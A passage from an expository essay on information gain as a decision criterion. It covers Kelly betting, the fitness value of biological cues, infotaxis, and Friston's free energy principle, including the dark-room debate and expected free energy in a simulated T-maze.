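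A gambler who wanted the highest expected wealth would instead stake everything on "true" after a positive result and on "false" after a negative one. Expected wealth would grow by 60% per bet. But each bet would carry a 20% chance of losing everything, and the gambler would have a 99% chance of being broke after 20 bets.

Kelly's use of the logarithm follows from reinvestment and assumes no particular taste for money. A gambler who reinvests multiplies the results of successive bets, and the logarithms of the multipliers add up. Kelly wrote that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximize his expected winnings. In the example, the wire would then be worth 60 cents a week, a figure unrelated to the 0.105 bits.

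The signal adds exactly its mutual information to the best growth rate at any odds, as long as the track keeps no share of the stakes. If the track takes a share, the signal can add less. With a 10% cut in the example, no bet is worth making after a positive result, and by Kelly's method the signal adds only 0.053 bits, or 3.7% per bet.

Kelly's gambler is in much the same position as the scientist in Bernardo's later argument, who reports a probability distribution and receives a logarithmic reward. The gambler reports a distribution by dividing the stakes, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the share placed on the actual outcome times the odds. At fair odds, the expected growth after a particular signal is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Kelly's gambler doesn't choose what to observe, but one who could choose among several wires at the same price,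 at a track that took no cut, should follow Lindley's rule and pick the wire with the largest mutual information.

### The fitness value of a cue

A population that reproduces resembles a gambler who reinvests winnings. Desert annual plants get only one chance to reproduce once they germinate, and a seed that germinates in a drought year dies without offspring. In many of these species, some seeds stay dormant for a year or more. Biologists call this bet-hedging, because the dormant seeds miss some good years but save the lineage from extinction in a bad one.

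Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, asked how much a lineage gains if its members can respond to a cue that helps predict what kind of year is coming. The unknown is the kind of year, the experiment's outcome is the cue, and the choice is the share of offspring that develop in each way. The fitness value of the cue is the increase it allows in the lineage's best long-run growth rate. This is the value of sample information with the logarithm of fitness as the utility.

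If every individual with the wrong form for the year dies, the problem is the same as Kelly's. The best strategy is to produce each form in proportion to the probability of the kind of year it suits, however many offspring the survivors leave. The fitness value of a cue is then exactly its mutual information with the kind of year. If years are favourable 90% of the time and the cue is right 80% of the time, its value is again 0.105 bits, or 7.5% more growth per generation.

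An organism with the wrong form for the year usually still leaves some offspring. In an example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the first form leaves five offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, while the second leaves one in a wet year and three in a dry year. They compare these with two imaginary extreme forms, one that leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year, and one that leaves 3.5 in a dry year and none in a wet year. The first real form does as well as a mixture with 5/7 of the wet-year extreme, since 5/7 × 7 = 5 and 2/7 × 3.5 = 1. The second does as well as a mixture with 1/7 of it. Mixing the two real forms can therefore produce any effective bet on a wet year between 1/7 and 5/7, but none outside that range.

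The cue is worth its full mutual information if the probability of a wet year lies in this range both before the cue and after every possible cue. Three cases show how much depends on this:

| Chance of a wet year | Accuracy of the cue | Mutual information (bits) | Fitness value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.646 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.105 | 0.0004 |

In the first case the probability moves to 0.7 or 0.3, both within the range. In the second, the cue shows what kind of year is coming, but the lineage has no form as specialised as the imaginary extremes. In the third, the best strategy without the cue is for all the offspring to take the first form, and this stays true with the cue unless it predicts a dry year. Even then the probability of a wet year is 0.692, so the best response is to switch only about 4% of the offspring to the second form.

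The fitness value of a cue can't exceed the mutual information. If p is the distribution of years and y the effective bets, the growth rate is a constant minus the entropy of p minus D(p ‖ y), the growth lost because the choice of forms is limited. A cue lowers the average entropy by the mutual information, but it can't lower the average divergence, because a lineage without the cue could always adopt the average of the bets it would have made with it.

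The proof assumes that everyone in a generation gets the same cue. *The Value of Information for Populations* (2010) showed that the bound can fail when chance affects individuals separately. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) proved that a signal each individual senses for itself is worth more on average than its mutual information, because selection favours those that happened to get a better signal. For example, suppose wet and dry years are equally common, the wrong form is fatal, and each individual independently reads the year correctly 80% of the time. If they all follow their own readings, 80% survive every year, compared with 50% without a signal. The gain is 0.678 bits, although each reading provides only 0.278 bits about the year.

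In these models, natural selection, rather than the individual, does something like deciding what to sense, over many generations. Selection favours the ability to detect a cue as long as the fitness given up for that ability is less than the cue's fitness value.

### Infotaxis

A bacterium can find food by moving towards higher concentrations. This fails for an animal that follows a smell through moving air or water, because turbulence breaks the smell into scattered patches, and the animal may detect nothing for long periods. In *‘Infotaxis’ as a strategy for searching without gradients* (2007), Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman proposed that a searcher in this situation should move to wherever it expects to learn most about where the source is.

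The searcher moves on a grid. It has a probability for each cell that could contain the source, and a model of how often it would detect the smell at any distance from the source. At every step it does the following:

1. For each neighbouring cell, and for staying put, it calculates how likely it is to find the source there and, if it doesn't, how likely it is to detect the smell zero times, once, twice and so on.
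2. It works out the posterior that each of these outcomes would produce, and the entropy of that posterior.
3. It makes the move with the largest expected fall in entropy.
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem with what it actually detects, and starts again.

If H is the present entropy, P(r) the probability that the source is in cell r, ρₖ(r) the probability of k detections there, and Hₖ the entropy after failing to find the source and detecting the smell k times, the expected fall is

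P(r) H + [1 − P(r)] Σ ρₖ(r) (H − Hₖ)

The first term favours cells that probably contain the source, because finding it removes all uncertainty. Shraiman called this "a very informative step" in Scientific American's *Helping Bomb-Sniffers Make Sense of Scents*. The second term favours places where the smell would give the most information about the source's location. A single quantity therefore balances acting on present beliefs against improving them.

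This quantity is Lindley's expected information gain. The unknown θ is the location of the source, the outcome x is what the searcher finds or smells after the move, and each possible move is a different experiment. The searcher chooses between them by Lindley's rule. Infotaxis is the closest to Lindley's proposal because none of the theories of coding, betting or growth involves a choice between experiments. By then, psychologists had also used the measure to study which questions people choose to ask. Vergassola and colleagues cite Shannon for the entropy, and Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, trace the strategy to earlier work on robot navigation.

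Unlike Lindley's scientist, who wants knowledge, a searcher wants to reach the source. Suppose the source is equally likely to be in any of four cells, and every cell is one step from every other. Entering one of the four reveals only whether the source is there, which has an expected gain of 0.811 bits. Entering a fifth, empty cell, where the smell would narrow the four candidates to two, has an expected gain of 1 bit, so a searcher using infotaxis goes there first. If it then checks the two remaining candidates in turn, it takes 2.5 steps on average to find the source, the same as a searcher that ignores the smell and checks all four cells in turn.

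Vergassola and colleagues proved that uncertainty sets a minimum on the expected search time. If the entropy is H nats, the expected search takes at least e^(H−1) steps, which is about 37 steps for 100 equally likely cells. Low uncertainty, however, does not guarantee a short search.

### How well infotaxis works

In simulations without wind on a grid of 512 by 512 cells, the average search time grew in proportion to the initial distance once that distance was large. A searcher that waited at each point long enough to measure a gradient would need a time that grows exponentially with distance. Very long searches were also much rarer than for a searcher moving at random. The searcher began by spiralling outwards when there was no wind, but in wind it zigzagged and sometimes made wide sweeps across the wind, as moths do.

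Vergassola and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of dye spreading through a turbulent jet of water. The searcher's model treated successive detections as independent, although the dye came in coherent patches. The search took about twice as long as it would have with independent detections. This is encouraging for a method that depends on its model, but the test covered only one kind of modelling error in one kind of flow.

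Loisy and Eloy later tested infotaxis in one to four dimensions. Under almost all conditions, it failed to find the source in fewer than 1 in 1,000 searches, whereas simple rules, such as always maximising the chance of finding the source on the next step, typically failed in more than 1% or even 10%. Most of the exceptions came from a flaw in infotaxis. If the smell lets the searcher locate the source exactly from a distance, the entropy is already zero, so no move can reduce it and infotaxis gives the searcher no reason to go there. Adding an instruction to go to a known source would fix this. They also found that very long searches, though rare, are more common than the exponential decline reported in 2007 would imply.

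Choosing moves by the total information gain over several steps, rather than one, shortened the search by 40% in a small one-dimensional problem but by only 3% in three dimensions. In one two-dimensional case, looking five steps ahead was worse than looking one step ahead, so a better plan for gaining information is not always better for reaching the source.

Loisy and Eloy had more success with a change to the goal. If D is the average distance to the source under the searcher's present beliefs, and H is now the entropy in bits, they estimate the remaining search time as

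D + 2^(H−1) − ½

The first term is the time it would take to travel to the source if its location were known. The others give the average time it would take to check 2^H equally likely cells if the searcher could jump between them. Their "space-aware" searcher chooses the move that minimises the expected logarithm of this sum. It beat ordinary infotaxis and had no settings to tune to the problem. Without D, the rule reduces to infotaxis, so the improvement comes entirely from accounting for the searcher's position. The room for improvement shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, which may explain why a rule that ignores distance does so well.

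It is much less certain that any animal searches this way. Vergassola and colleagues warned that similar paths do not imply similar mechanisms, and found it hard to imagine a single cell doing the calculations. Direct comparison is difficult even for insects. *History dependence in insect flight decisions during odor tracking* points out that an insect's own movements determine what it smells, so researchers can't give a simulated searcher the same sequence of smells as an insect without forcing it off the path its own rule would choose. *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* describes artificial agents that learned to track smells from local measurements alone, without Bayesian calculations over a map of the whole area. Their paths looked more like animals' paths than infotactic paths do.

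## The free energy principle, 2005 to 2012

Infotaxis is a rule for finding the source of a smell, whereas Karl Friston intends the free energy principle to cover everything organisms do. The principle began as a theory of perception. *A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) starts from the premise that the sensory brain evolved to infer the causes of its input, and treats this inference as a problem in statistics. By 2010 Friston had extended the same mathematics to action and to how organisms stay alive.

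In this literature, the unknown is a hidden state s, such as whether a predator is nearby, and the outcome is an observation o, such as a rustle in the grass. These correspond to θ and x in Lindley's theory.

### Why an organism should avoid improbable sensations

Friston's argument starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a small share of the conditions it could be in. A human body stays close to 37 °C, and a fish stays in water. *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, a 2023 paper on complexity and cities, describes Friston's example of an imaginary snowflake with wings, which must avoid air warm enough to melt it. An organism's sensations depend on its condition, so they also stay within a limited range, with a few kinds common and the rest rare.

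A distribution like this has low entropy. Entropy is the average surprisal of the observations, where the surprisal of an observation o is −ln p(o). An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 has 6.9 nats. If observations occur over time as often as their probabilities imply, the entropy of an organism's sensations equals its long-run average surprisal. An organism can therefore keep this entropy low by avoiding high surprisal from moment to moment.

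To survive, an organism must keep its sensations within the right range as well as a narrow one. A body in a freezer, for example, has a very steady temperature. Friston therefore calculates surprisal from the organism's generative model, a joint distribution p(s, o) over hidden states and observations. Evolution and learning shape this model so that it gives high probability to the observations typical of a healthy life. Being out of water then has high surprisal for a fish but not for a cat. Surprisal is not the feeling of surprise, and an organism doesn't have to be aware of its model. Friston later tried to derive this argument from the physics of systems that keep a stable boundary.

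### A bound on surprisal

To calculate the surprisal of an observation, an organism would need p(o), which is the sum of p(s, o) over every possible hidden state. If its surroundings had 30 features that could each be present or absent, the sum would have more than a billion terms. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2026) calls the sum "obviously intractable" for a brain.

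Friston's solution is to minimise something else. Let q(s) be the organism's approximate posterior, meaning its current beliefs about the hidden state. The variational free energy is

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)]

The joint probability p(s, o) equals p(s | o) p(o), and substituting this gives

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

Free energy is the surprisal plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the organism's beliefs from the exact posterior. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal, and the two are equal when the beliefs match the posterior. An organism that keeps its free energy low therefore keeps its surprisal low too.

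The definition of F uses only the organism's own beliefs and its model. If q treats the 30 features as independent, and each feature in the model depends on only a few others, the huge sum breaks up into many small ones. Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, asked what free energy added, since minimising surprise seemed to be a sufficient explanation. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, Friston (2010) answered that an agent cannot quantify surprise but can quantify free energy.

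Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, trace the idea to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network from 1995. One set of its connections guesses the hidden causes of an input, and another generates simulated inputs from simulated causes. The name comes from a third way of writing the formula:

F = −Σ q(s) ln p(s, o) − H(q)

Variational free energy has the form of an average energy minus an entropy, like the Helmholtz free energy in thermodynamics, which is the most work a system at constant temperature and volume can do. The resemblance is mathematical, and an animal that lowers its variational free energy doesn't necessarily burn fewer calories.

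### Perception and action

The joint probability also equals p(o | s) p(s), which splits free energy in a different way:

F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

The first term, which Friston calls complexity, measures how far the beliefs have moved from the prior. The sum after the minus sign is the accuracy, which is high if the beliefs made the observation probable. Free energy is therefore complexity minus accuracy.

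Suppose that the hidden state is whether the hypothesis with prior 0.9 is true, and that the 80% test comes out negative. The surprisal of this result is −ln 0.26, or 1.347 nats. The free energy depends on what the organism now believes:

| New probability of the hypothesis | Complexity (nats) | Inaccuracy (nats) | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no change) | 0 | 1.471 | 1.471 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 1.332 | 1.377 |
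| 0.692 (exact posterior) | 0.164 | 1.183 | 1.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 1.427 |

An organism that ignores the result adds no complexity to its beliefs but explains the result badly. Lowering its probability to 0.5 explains the result better than stopping at 0.692, but the extra complexity outweighs the improvement. Free energy is lowest at 0.692, the posterior that Bayes' theorem gives. In Friston's theory, perception is this adjustment of beliefs. It can close the gap between free energy and surprisal, but it can't reduce the surprisal itself, because the observation has already happened.

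For quantities with normal errors, the same calculation becomes a matter of prediction errors. Suppose that the prior has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², the observation has error variance σ², and the organism's estimate is m. Apart from a constant, the free energy is then

½ [(o − m)²/σ² + (m − μ₀)²/σ₀²]

With μ₀ = 0, σ₀² = 4, σ² = 1 and a reading of 5, the minimum is at m = 4. Each squared error is weighted by its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. Friston proposed that the cortex does something similar, with some connections carrying prediction errors up to higher areas and others carrying predictions back down. In one of his simulations, an artificial bird heard songs generated from two hidden settings and estimated both accurately within about 0.6 seconds by lowering its free energy.

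Action changes the observation instead of the beliefs. Complexity depends only on the beliefs and the prior, so action can lower free energy only by improving accuracy, which means bringing about the sensations the organism expects. In Kenny's description, the body's predictions about its own sensations set off reflexes that contract muscles or release hormones until the predictions come true. Friston simulated an arm whose model predicted that its finger would move to a target as if pulled by an elastic band. The arm moved there quickly and smoothly, although Friston had given it no separate goal or reward.

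Active inference is the theory that perception and action both minimise free energy. An ordinary explanation of why someone drinks combines a belief that water quenches thirst with a desire to quench it. In active inference, the person expects to be drinking and acts to remove the difference between that expectation and what they feel.

### Information gain as a cost

With exact inference, the negative result has a surprisal of 1.35 nats, of which complexity makes up 0.16 and inaccuracy 1.18. The complexity is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. In Lindley's tradition, this divergence is the observed information gain (0.237 bits), which the scientist ran the test to obtain, whereas Friston's formula treats it as a penalty.

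For perception this makes no difference. Once the result is in, both theories recommend the same posterior. They can disagree when an organism chooses what to observe. If it can foresee the probabilities of the possible observations and infers their causes exactly, its average surprisal is

H(o) = I(s; o) + H(o | s)

This is Shannon's formula for mutual information, rearranged. The average complexity is Lindley's expected information gain, and the average inaccuracy is the noise in the observation. For the 80% test, 0.573 = 0.073 + 0.500 nats. The next table compares it with three other tests of the same hypothesis:

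| Test | Average surprisal (nats) | Expected information gain (nats) | Average noise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.573 | 0.073 | 0.500 |
| Broken: positive 80% of the time, whatever the truth | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Stuck: always positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lindley's scientist would rank the perfect test, which is always right, first and the 80% test second. An organism that chose by average surprisal would rank the stuck test first and the 80% test last. A test with less noise can have both lower average surprisal and higher information, as the perfect test does compared with the 80% test. But between two tests with the same noise, the less informative one always has the lower average surprisal.

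### The dark room

A dark, silent room resembles the stuck test. Every observation is the same, so there is no noise or information, and someone who knows what to expect there has an average surprisal of zero. If organisms minimise surprisal, why don't they find such a room and stay in it? Friends and colleagues invariably respond with this question, according to a paper of Friston's quoted in *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

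*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark) about why an animal that minimizes surprisal would ever leave a dark room. Friston answered that surprisal depends on the animal's model as well as on its sensations. An animal whose model predicts a varied environment will find a dark room surprising and leave, while animals that live in caves have models that predict darkness.

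The entropy formula assumed that observations occur as often as the model predicts. An organism that goes somewhere new can break that assumption. If r(o) is how often each observation really occurs, the average surprisal under the model is

−Σ r(o) ln p(o) = H(r) + D(r ‖ p)

The dark room reduces the first term, the entropy of the sensations, to zero. But the second term, which measures how far the sensations differ from the model's predictions, can be large. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) therefore dismisses the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

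The reply works only with a particular kind of model. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.5 to being in a field, 0.3 to being in a wood and 0.2 to being in a dark burrow. Staying in the burrow has an average surprisal of 1.61 nats, whereas dividing its time in the proportions the model predicts has 1.03, so the animal should leave the burrow. But staying in the field has only 0.69, so the animal should go there and never leave. In general, if the model gives each observation a fixed probability, average surprisal is lowest when the most probable observation happens every time.

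To avoid this, the model has to predict change. If the animal gives a probability of only 0.05 to seeing the same place twice in a row, and divides the rest equally between the other two, its surprise is 3.00 nats for each step it stays and 0.74 for each step it moves. Friston argued that animals in a changing world do have such models, which "embody itinerant wandering through sensory states". He had already built one into a simulated car. The car had to reach a spot on a hill too steep to climb directly, so it first needed to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston gave it a model that predicted friction would push it forward everywhere except at the target. The car explored because it acted to make this prediction true, and it kept moving until it found the target.

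But an animal that leaves a dark room because it expects daylight isn't seeking information. The 2013 paper also distinguishes why organisms don't seek out dull places from why they actively explore new ones. The 2012 reply explains only the first.

### Where do the expectations come from?

Thornton thought the reply made the principle too easy to satisfy. If organisms judge surprise only by how often they receive each sensation, they should head for the dark room. But if they can have any model, any behaviour minimises surprise under some model, and the principle is true by definition.

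He illustrated this with four robots that film a football match and minimise surprise. A blob of pink pixels appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot assigns probabilities to the colours of solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. The second uses the statistics of the image, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third expects neighbouring pixels to form a texture, and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands football, realises there is a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

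Friston replied that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy, so that each environment has a single best inhabitant. Clark objected that many species survive in the same wood. Friston answered that one could in principle rank them by the entropy of their sensations over time. But this raises the dark room problem again, this time about species, because if two animals survived equally well, the one with more predictable sensations would rank higher. Clark also suspected that much of the human mind reflects accidents of evolution and culture that the principle doesn't explain.

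Friston accepted part of the charge of triviality, agreeing that "agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently" is a truism. In his view, free energy explains how agents stay in those states. An agent can use this bound on surprise only by inferring the causes of its sensations, so the principle explains why animals perceive. Thornton could not see why a particular way of bounding surprise should affect how long an animal lives.

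Friston later conceded more. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) calls the principle "so simple that it is (almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't tell anyone how to throw a ball. Someone who commits to a specific generative model has a theory that experiments can refute. On this view, a successful prediction about an animal supports the model the researcher chose, but it is less clear how much it supports the principle.

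### The exchange of 2020

The debate resumed with *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), in which the psychologists Sun and Firestone applied Thornton's worry to predictive processing, the family of theories on which the mind's main aim is to minimise prediction error. They first rejected the obvious answer that hunger would drive a person out of the room because, as the philosopher Colin Klein had pointed out, hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. It gets steadily worse until the person dies.

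They agreed that people who predict that they don't linger in dark rooms would leave them. But they compared this explanation to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without any reward, Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so loose that it could explain anything. In the same way, one could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still.

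Sun and Firestone also asked why a thirsty person who predicts drinking should go and find water, when it might be easier to drop the prediction. People on hunger strike or a religious fast do seem to revise their predictions about eating and drinking, which counts against the possible answer that some predictions can't be revised.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answered that organisms make optimistic predictions, for example that their blood sugar will be adequate even in a famine, and that precision determines whether they act on a prediction or give it up. The formula for normal errors shows how this could work. If the prior variance is 0.01 instead of 4, a reading of 5 moves the estimate only from 0 to 0.05, so nearly all of the prediction error remains until the organism acts. They suggest that a hunger striker's social expectations temporarily have more precision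 than the bodily ones.

The answer depends on how good the evidence about precision is. If researchers infer a prediction's precision from whether the person acted on it, they can fit any behaviour. Van de Cruys and colleagues mention one case with independent evidence. Placebos can relieve pain, and the size of the effect changes when experimenters manipulate how confident people are that relief is coming. No comparable evidence supports their account of the hunger striker.

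Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, replied by imagining a more comfortable room, with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. It meets every bodily expectation, but few people would want to stay. If the optimistic predictions also include seeing friends and going on hikes, the theory has reintroduced desires and called them predictions, because what counts as optimistic depends on what a person wants. For a hermit, it might be a day alone.

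They also pointed to pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts drinking too much at a party may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. But if people acted to make their predictions come true, this person would drink more. A defender could say that the prediction has too little precision to control action, but would need independent evidence for this. In a separate letter about the exchange, Klein argued that a theory of motivation must not only fit behaviour but also explain how a brain with limited space, speed and energy could work that way.

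Seth, Millidge and colleagues defended the principle differently in *Curious Inferences*. They described it as a framework that generates testable hypotheses rather than a hypothesis itself, and argued that organisms minimise free energy over the long term. Leaving the room may increase prediction error now, but what the organism learns about the world may reduce it later. Their formal version replaces free energy with expected free energy, in which expected information gain counts in favour of an action instead of against it. Sun and Firestone objected that the reply doesn't specify how long the long term is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and they doubted that any of these explains why a terminally ill person would set out on one last adventure.

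## Expected free energy and the choice of observations, since 2012

In 2012, Friston, Rick Adams, Laurent Perrinet and Michael Breakspear described a simulated observer that chose where to look in order to gain information, much as Lindley's scientist chooses experiments. In 2015, Friston and other colleagues extended the method to agents that also had goals, such as getting food, by scoring each plan on both the information and the outcomes it was expected to bring.

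### Eye movements as experiments

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes about three times a second to take in a scene. The psychologist Richard Gregory had compared perceptions to scientific hypotheses. Friston and his three colleagues added that eye movements could be the experiments that test them. Their simulated observer calculated how uncertain it could expect to be about the scene after looking at each place in a picture, and it looked where this expected uncertainty was lowest. This is Lindley's rule, which infotaxis uses to choose steps.

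In active inference, action fulfils expectations, so the observer had to expect to look at the most informative places. Friston and his colleagues argued that organisms should have this expectation because they can keep their sensations predictable only by sampling their surroundings efficiently.

*What is value* (2012) reports a simulation of this kind. While the eye rested on one place, the correct hypothesis became more probable than the alternatives, and uncertainty fell each time the eye reached a new informative place. Uncertainty rose briefly during each movement, because the observer also had to predict how the image would change as its eye moved, and then usually settled at a lower level than before.

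### Expected free energy

In 2015 Friston and five colleagues considered an agent that, unlike the observer of 2012, prefers some observations to others. The agent compares policies, which are sequences of actions, by a score called expected free energy, where lower is better.

Variational free energy measures how well an agent's beliefs fit an observation it has already made. Expected free energy applies a similar formula to observations the agent has yet to make. Let q(s | π) be the agent's prediction of the hidden state if it follows policy π, and let q(s, o | π) be its prediction of the state and the observation together. The expected free energy is

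G(π) = Σ q(s, o | π) [ln q(s | π) − ln p(s, o)]

The sum runs over all states and observations. The model p(s, o) now includes the agent's preferences. It equals p(s | o) C(o), where C(o) is the preference distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. Substituting this gives

G(π) = Σ q(s, o | π) [ln q(s | π) − ln p(s | o)] − Σ q(o | π) ln C(o)

The next step is an approximation. It replaces p(s | o) with q(s | o, π), the posterior the agent expects to hold after following the policy and observing o:

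G(π) ≈ Σ q(s, o | π) [ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π)] − Σ q(o | π) ln C(o)

For each observation, the first sum now contains minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prediction. Therefore

G(π) ≈ −Σ q(o | π) D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)) − Σ q(o | π) ln C(o)

The average divergence in this formula is the policy's epistemic value. The last sum, without its minus sign, is the expected log preference. A good policy has a high total of the two.

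The approximation lowers G by the average divergence between the two posteriors, so the last line is a lower bound on the original definition. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay avoid this problem in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (2025) by taking the last line as the definition. They also stress that the preference distribution is separate from the model the agent uses to predict the world. In the earlier theory, one model represented both preferences and predictions, so a thirsty animal had to expect water. When the two are separate, the animal can want water and correctly predict that it won't find any.

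Epistemic value is Lindley's expected information gain, with a policy in place of the experiment. Information gain was a cost in variational free energy, but here it counts in a policy's favour. Whether this reversal follows from the free energy principle or is an extra assumption is the subject of Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*

The agent gives each policy a probability proportional to e^(−G), so a policy whose G is lower by one nat is 2.7 times as probable. The 2015 version also multiplied G by a factor representing the agent's confidence in its policies. In simulations, this factor rose and fell rather like the firing of dopamine cells in animals learning to expect a reward.

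Any scale of rewards can serve as log preferences, because adding a constant so that the corresponding probabilities sum to one doesn't change the agent's choices. But multiplying the rewards by ten makes the agent less curious, because the formula gives equal weight to one nat of information and one unit of log preference.

### Risk and ambiguity

Bayes' theorem gives a second way to split the score. The posterior q(s | o, π) equals p(o | s) q(s | π) / q(o | π), so the difference ln q(s | π) − ln q(s | o, π) equals ln q(o | π) − ln p(o | s). Substituting this into the definition of van Oostrum and colleagues gives

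G(π) = Σ q(s | π) H[p(o | s)] + D(q(o | π) ‖ C(o))

The first term, ambiguity, is the average noise in the observations. The second, risk, is the divergence of the agent's predicted observations from its preferred ones. Some versions of the theory measure risk over hidden states instead of observations, which gives a score at least as high.

The four tests of the hypothesis with prior 0.9 show the effect of the new score. The table gives the expected free energy of each test for an agent that doesn't mind which result it gets, and for one whose preference distribution gives a positive result a probability of 0.9:

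| Test | Expected information gain (nats) | G with no preference | G with a preference for positive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.073 | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| Broken: positive 80% of the time, whatever the truth | 0 | 0.693 | 0.545 |
| Stuck: always positive | 0 | 0.693 | 0.105 |

Without preferences, the agent ranks the tests as Lindley's scientist would, and the stuck test, which had the lowest average surprisal, ties for last. An agent that prefers positive results still ranks the perfect test first, because its information outweighs the negative results it sometimes gives. But it ranks the stuck test, and even the broken test, above the 80% test. A scientist who scored instruments partly by how often they gave a hoped-for result could therefore choose one that always gives that result over a moderately good one.

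Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, accept that information terms like the one in expected free energy can act as rewards for exploration under certain conditions, but point out that they can also represent the cost of processing information for an agent with limited capacity.

### Hidden states and parameters

Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019), in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, distinguish two kinds of exploration. One reduces an agent's uncertainty about hidden states of the present situation, such as which of two boxes contains food today. The other reduces uncertainty about the parameters of the agent's model of how the world generally works, such as how often the left-hand box contains food. Both can be part of epistemic value, and Lindley's formula applies to each.

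As an agent gathers observations, the expected gain from the two kinds of information falls at different rates. Suppose the agent thinks every possible frequency for the left-hand box is equally likely. Opening the box once gives it an expected 0.193 nats about the frequency. After it has found food ten times and nothing ten times, opening the box again gives an expected 0.022 nats. But if the food moves at random every day, a sign that reveals today's location gives 0.69 nats each morning, however many days the agent has been looking.

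In most versions of active inference, the agent learns parameters by keeping counts. If it isn't sure what state it was in, it divides the count among the possible states. An agent that is 70% sure the food was on the left adds 0.7 to its count for the left and 0.3 to its count for the right.

### A mouse in a T-maze

In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (2021), Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues compared three simulated agents in a T-shaped maze that Friston had used in 2015. A mouse starts at the centre and can move twice. Cheese is in either the left or the right arm, with equal probability, and the mouse can't leave either of these arms once it has entered. The lower arm contains a cue that shows where the cheese is.

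The mouse's log preference is +6 for finding the cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 for everything else. The arms are 98% reliable, so even the correct arm produces the bad outcome 2% of the time. Before its first move, the mouse can compare its options as follows:

| First move | Expected log preference | Expected information about the cheese (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 |
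| Go to the cue | 0 | 0.69 |
| Go to the left or right arm | 0 | 0.60 |

The cue removes all the uncertainty between two equally likely locations, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An arm is slightly less informative because of the 2% error. The arm's expected log preference is zero because the mouse is as likely to lose 6 as to gain 6. The options therefore differ only in information, and the mouse should go to the cue. If the cue then points left, the left arm has an expected log preference of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76, and the mouse should go there.

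Sajid and colleagues ran three agents for 50 trials each. The first minimised expected free energy, the second maximised expected information gain and the third maximised expected utility. The cheese was in the left arm on most trials and in the right arm on four. The agents couldn't learn this because the researchers had switched off learning between trials.

The active inference agent went to the cue and then to the cheese throughout the 50 trials. The information maximiser also went to the cue, but then stayed there or returned to the centre, since visiting the arms would give it no more information. The utility maximiser was equally likely to start by staying at the centre or going to the cue. If it saw the cue, it used it. Otherwise it chose among the three arms without knowing where the cheese was, and on the first trial it picked the wrong one.

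Sajid and colleagues also kept a score that did not affect the agents' choices. An agent gained 5 points for finding the cheese after visiting the cue, gained 10 for finding it directly, and lost 10 for going to the wrong arm. Only the active inference agent consistently scored well. No agent went straight to an arm, which Sajid and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about where the cheese was. This explanation is incomplete for the utility maximiser, because guessing immediately had the same expected utility as staying at the centre.

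The cue's advantage over an arm is only 0.1 nats. This is enough for an agent that always takes the most probable action, but an agent that samples policies according to their probabilities behaves much less reliably. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version of the maze, for example, a reward is only one nat better than nothing, and a loss is one nat worse. The policies that start with the cue have a total probability of 0.30, compared with 0.27 for those that start with the left arm and 0.27 for those that start with the right. Once the cue has pointed right, the agent goes to the right arm with a probability of 0.52.

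Programs often take the shortcut of scoring each future step separately and adding up the results, which can count the same information twice. In their example, the most probable policy at the start is to go to the cue and stay there, because a second look at the cue is credited with another 0.69 nats even though it would reveal nothing new. The agent can correct this when it recalculates the scores after its first move.

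### Decision theory plus optimal design?

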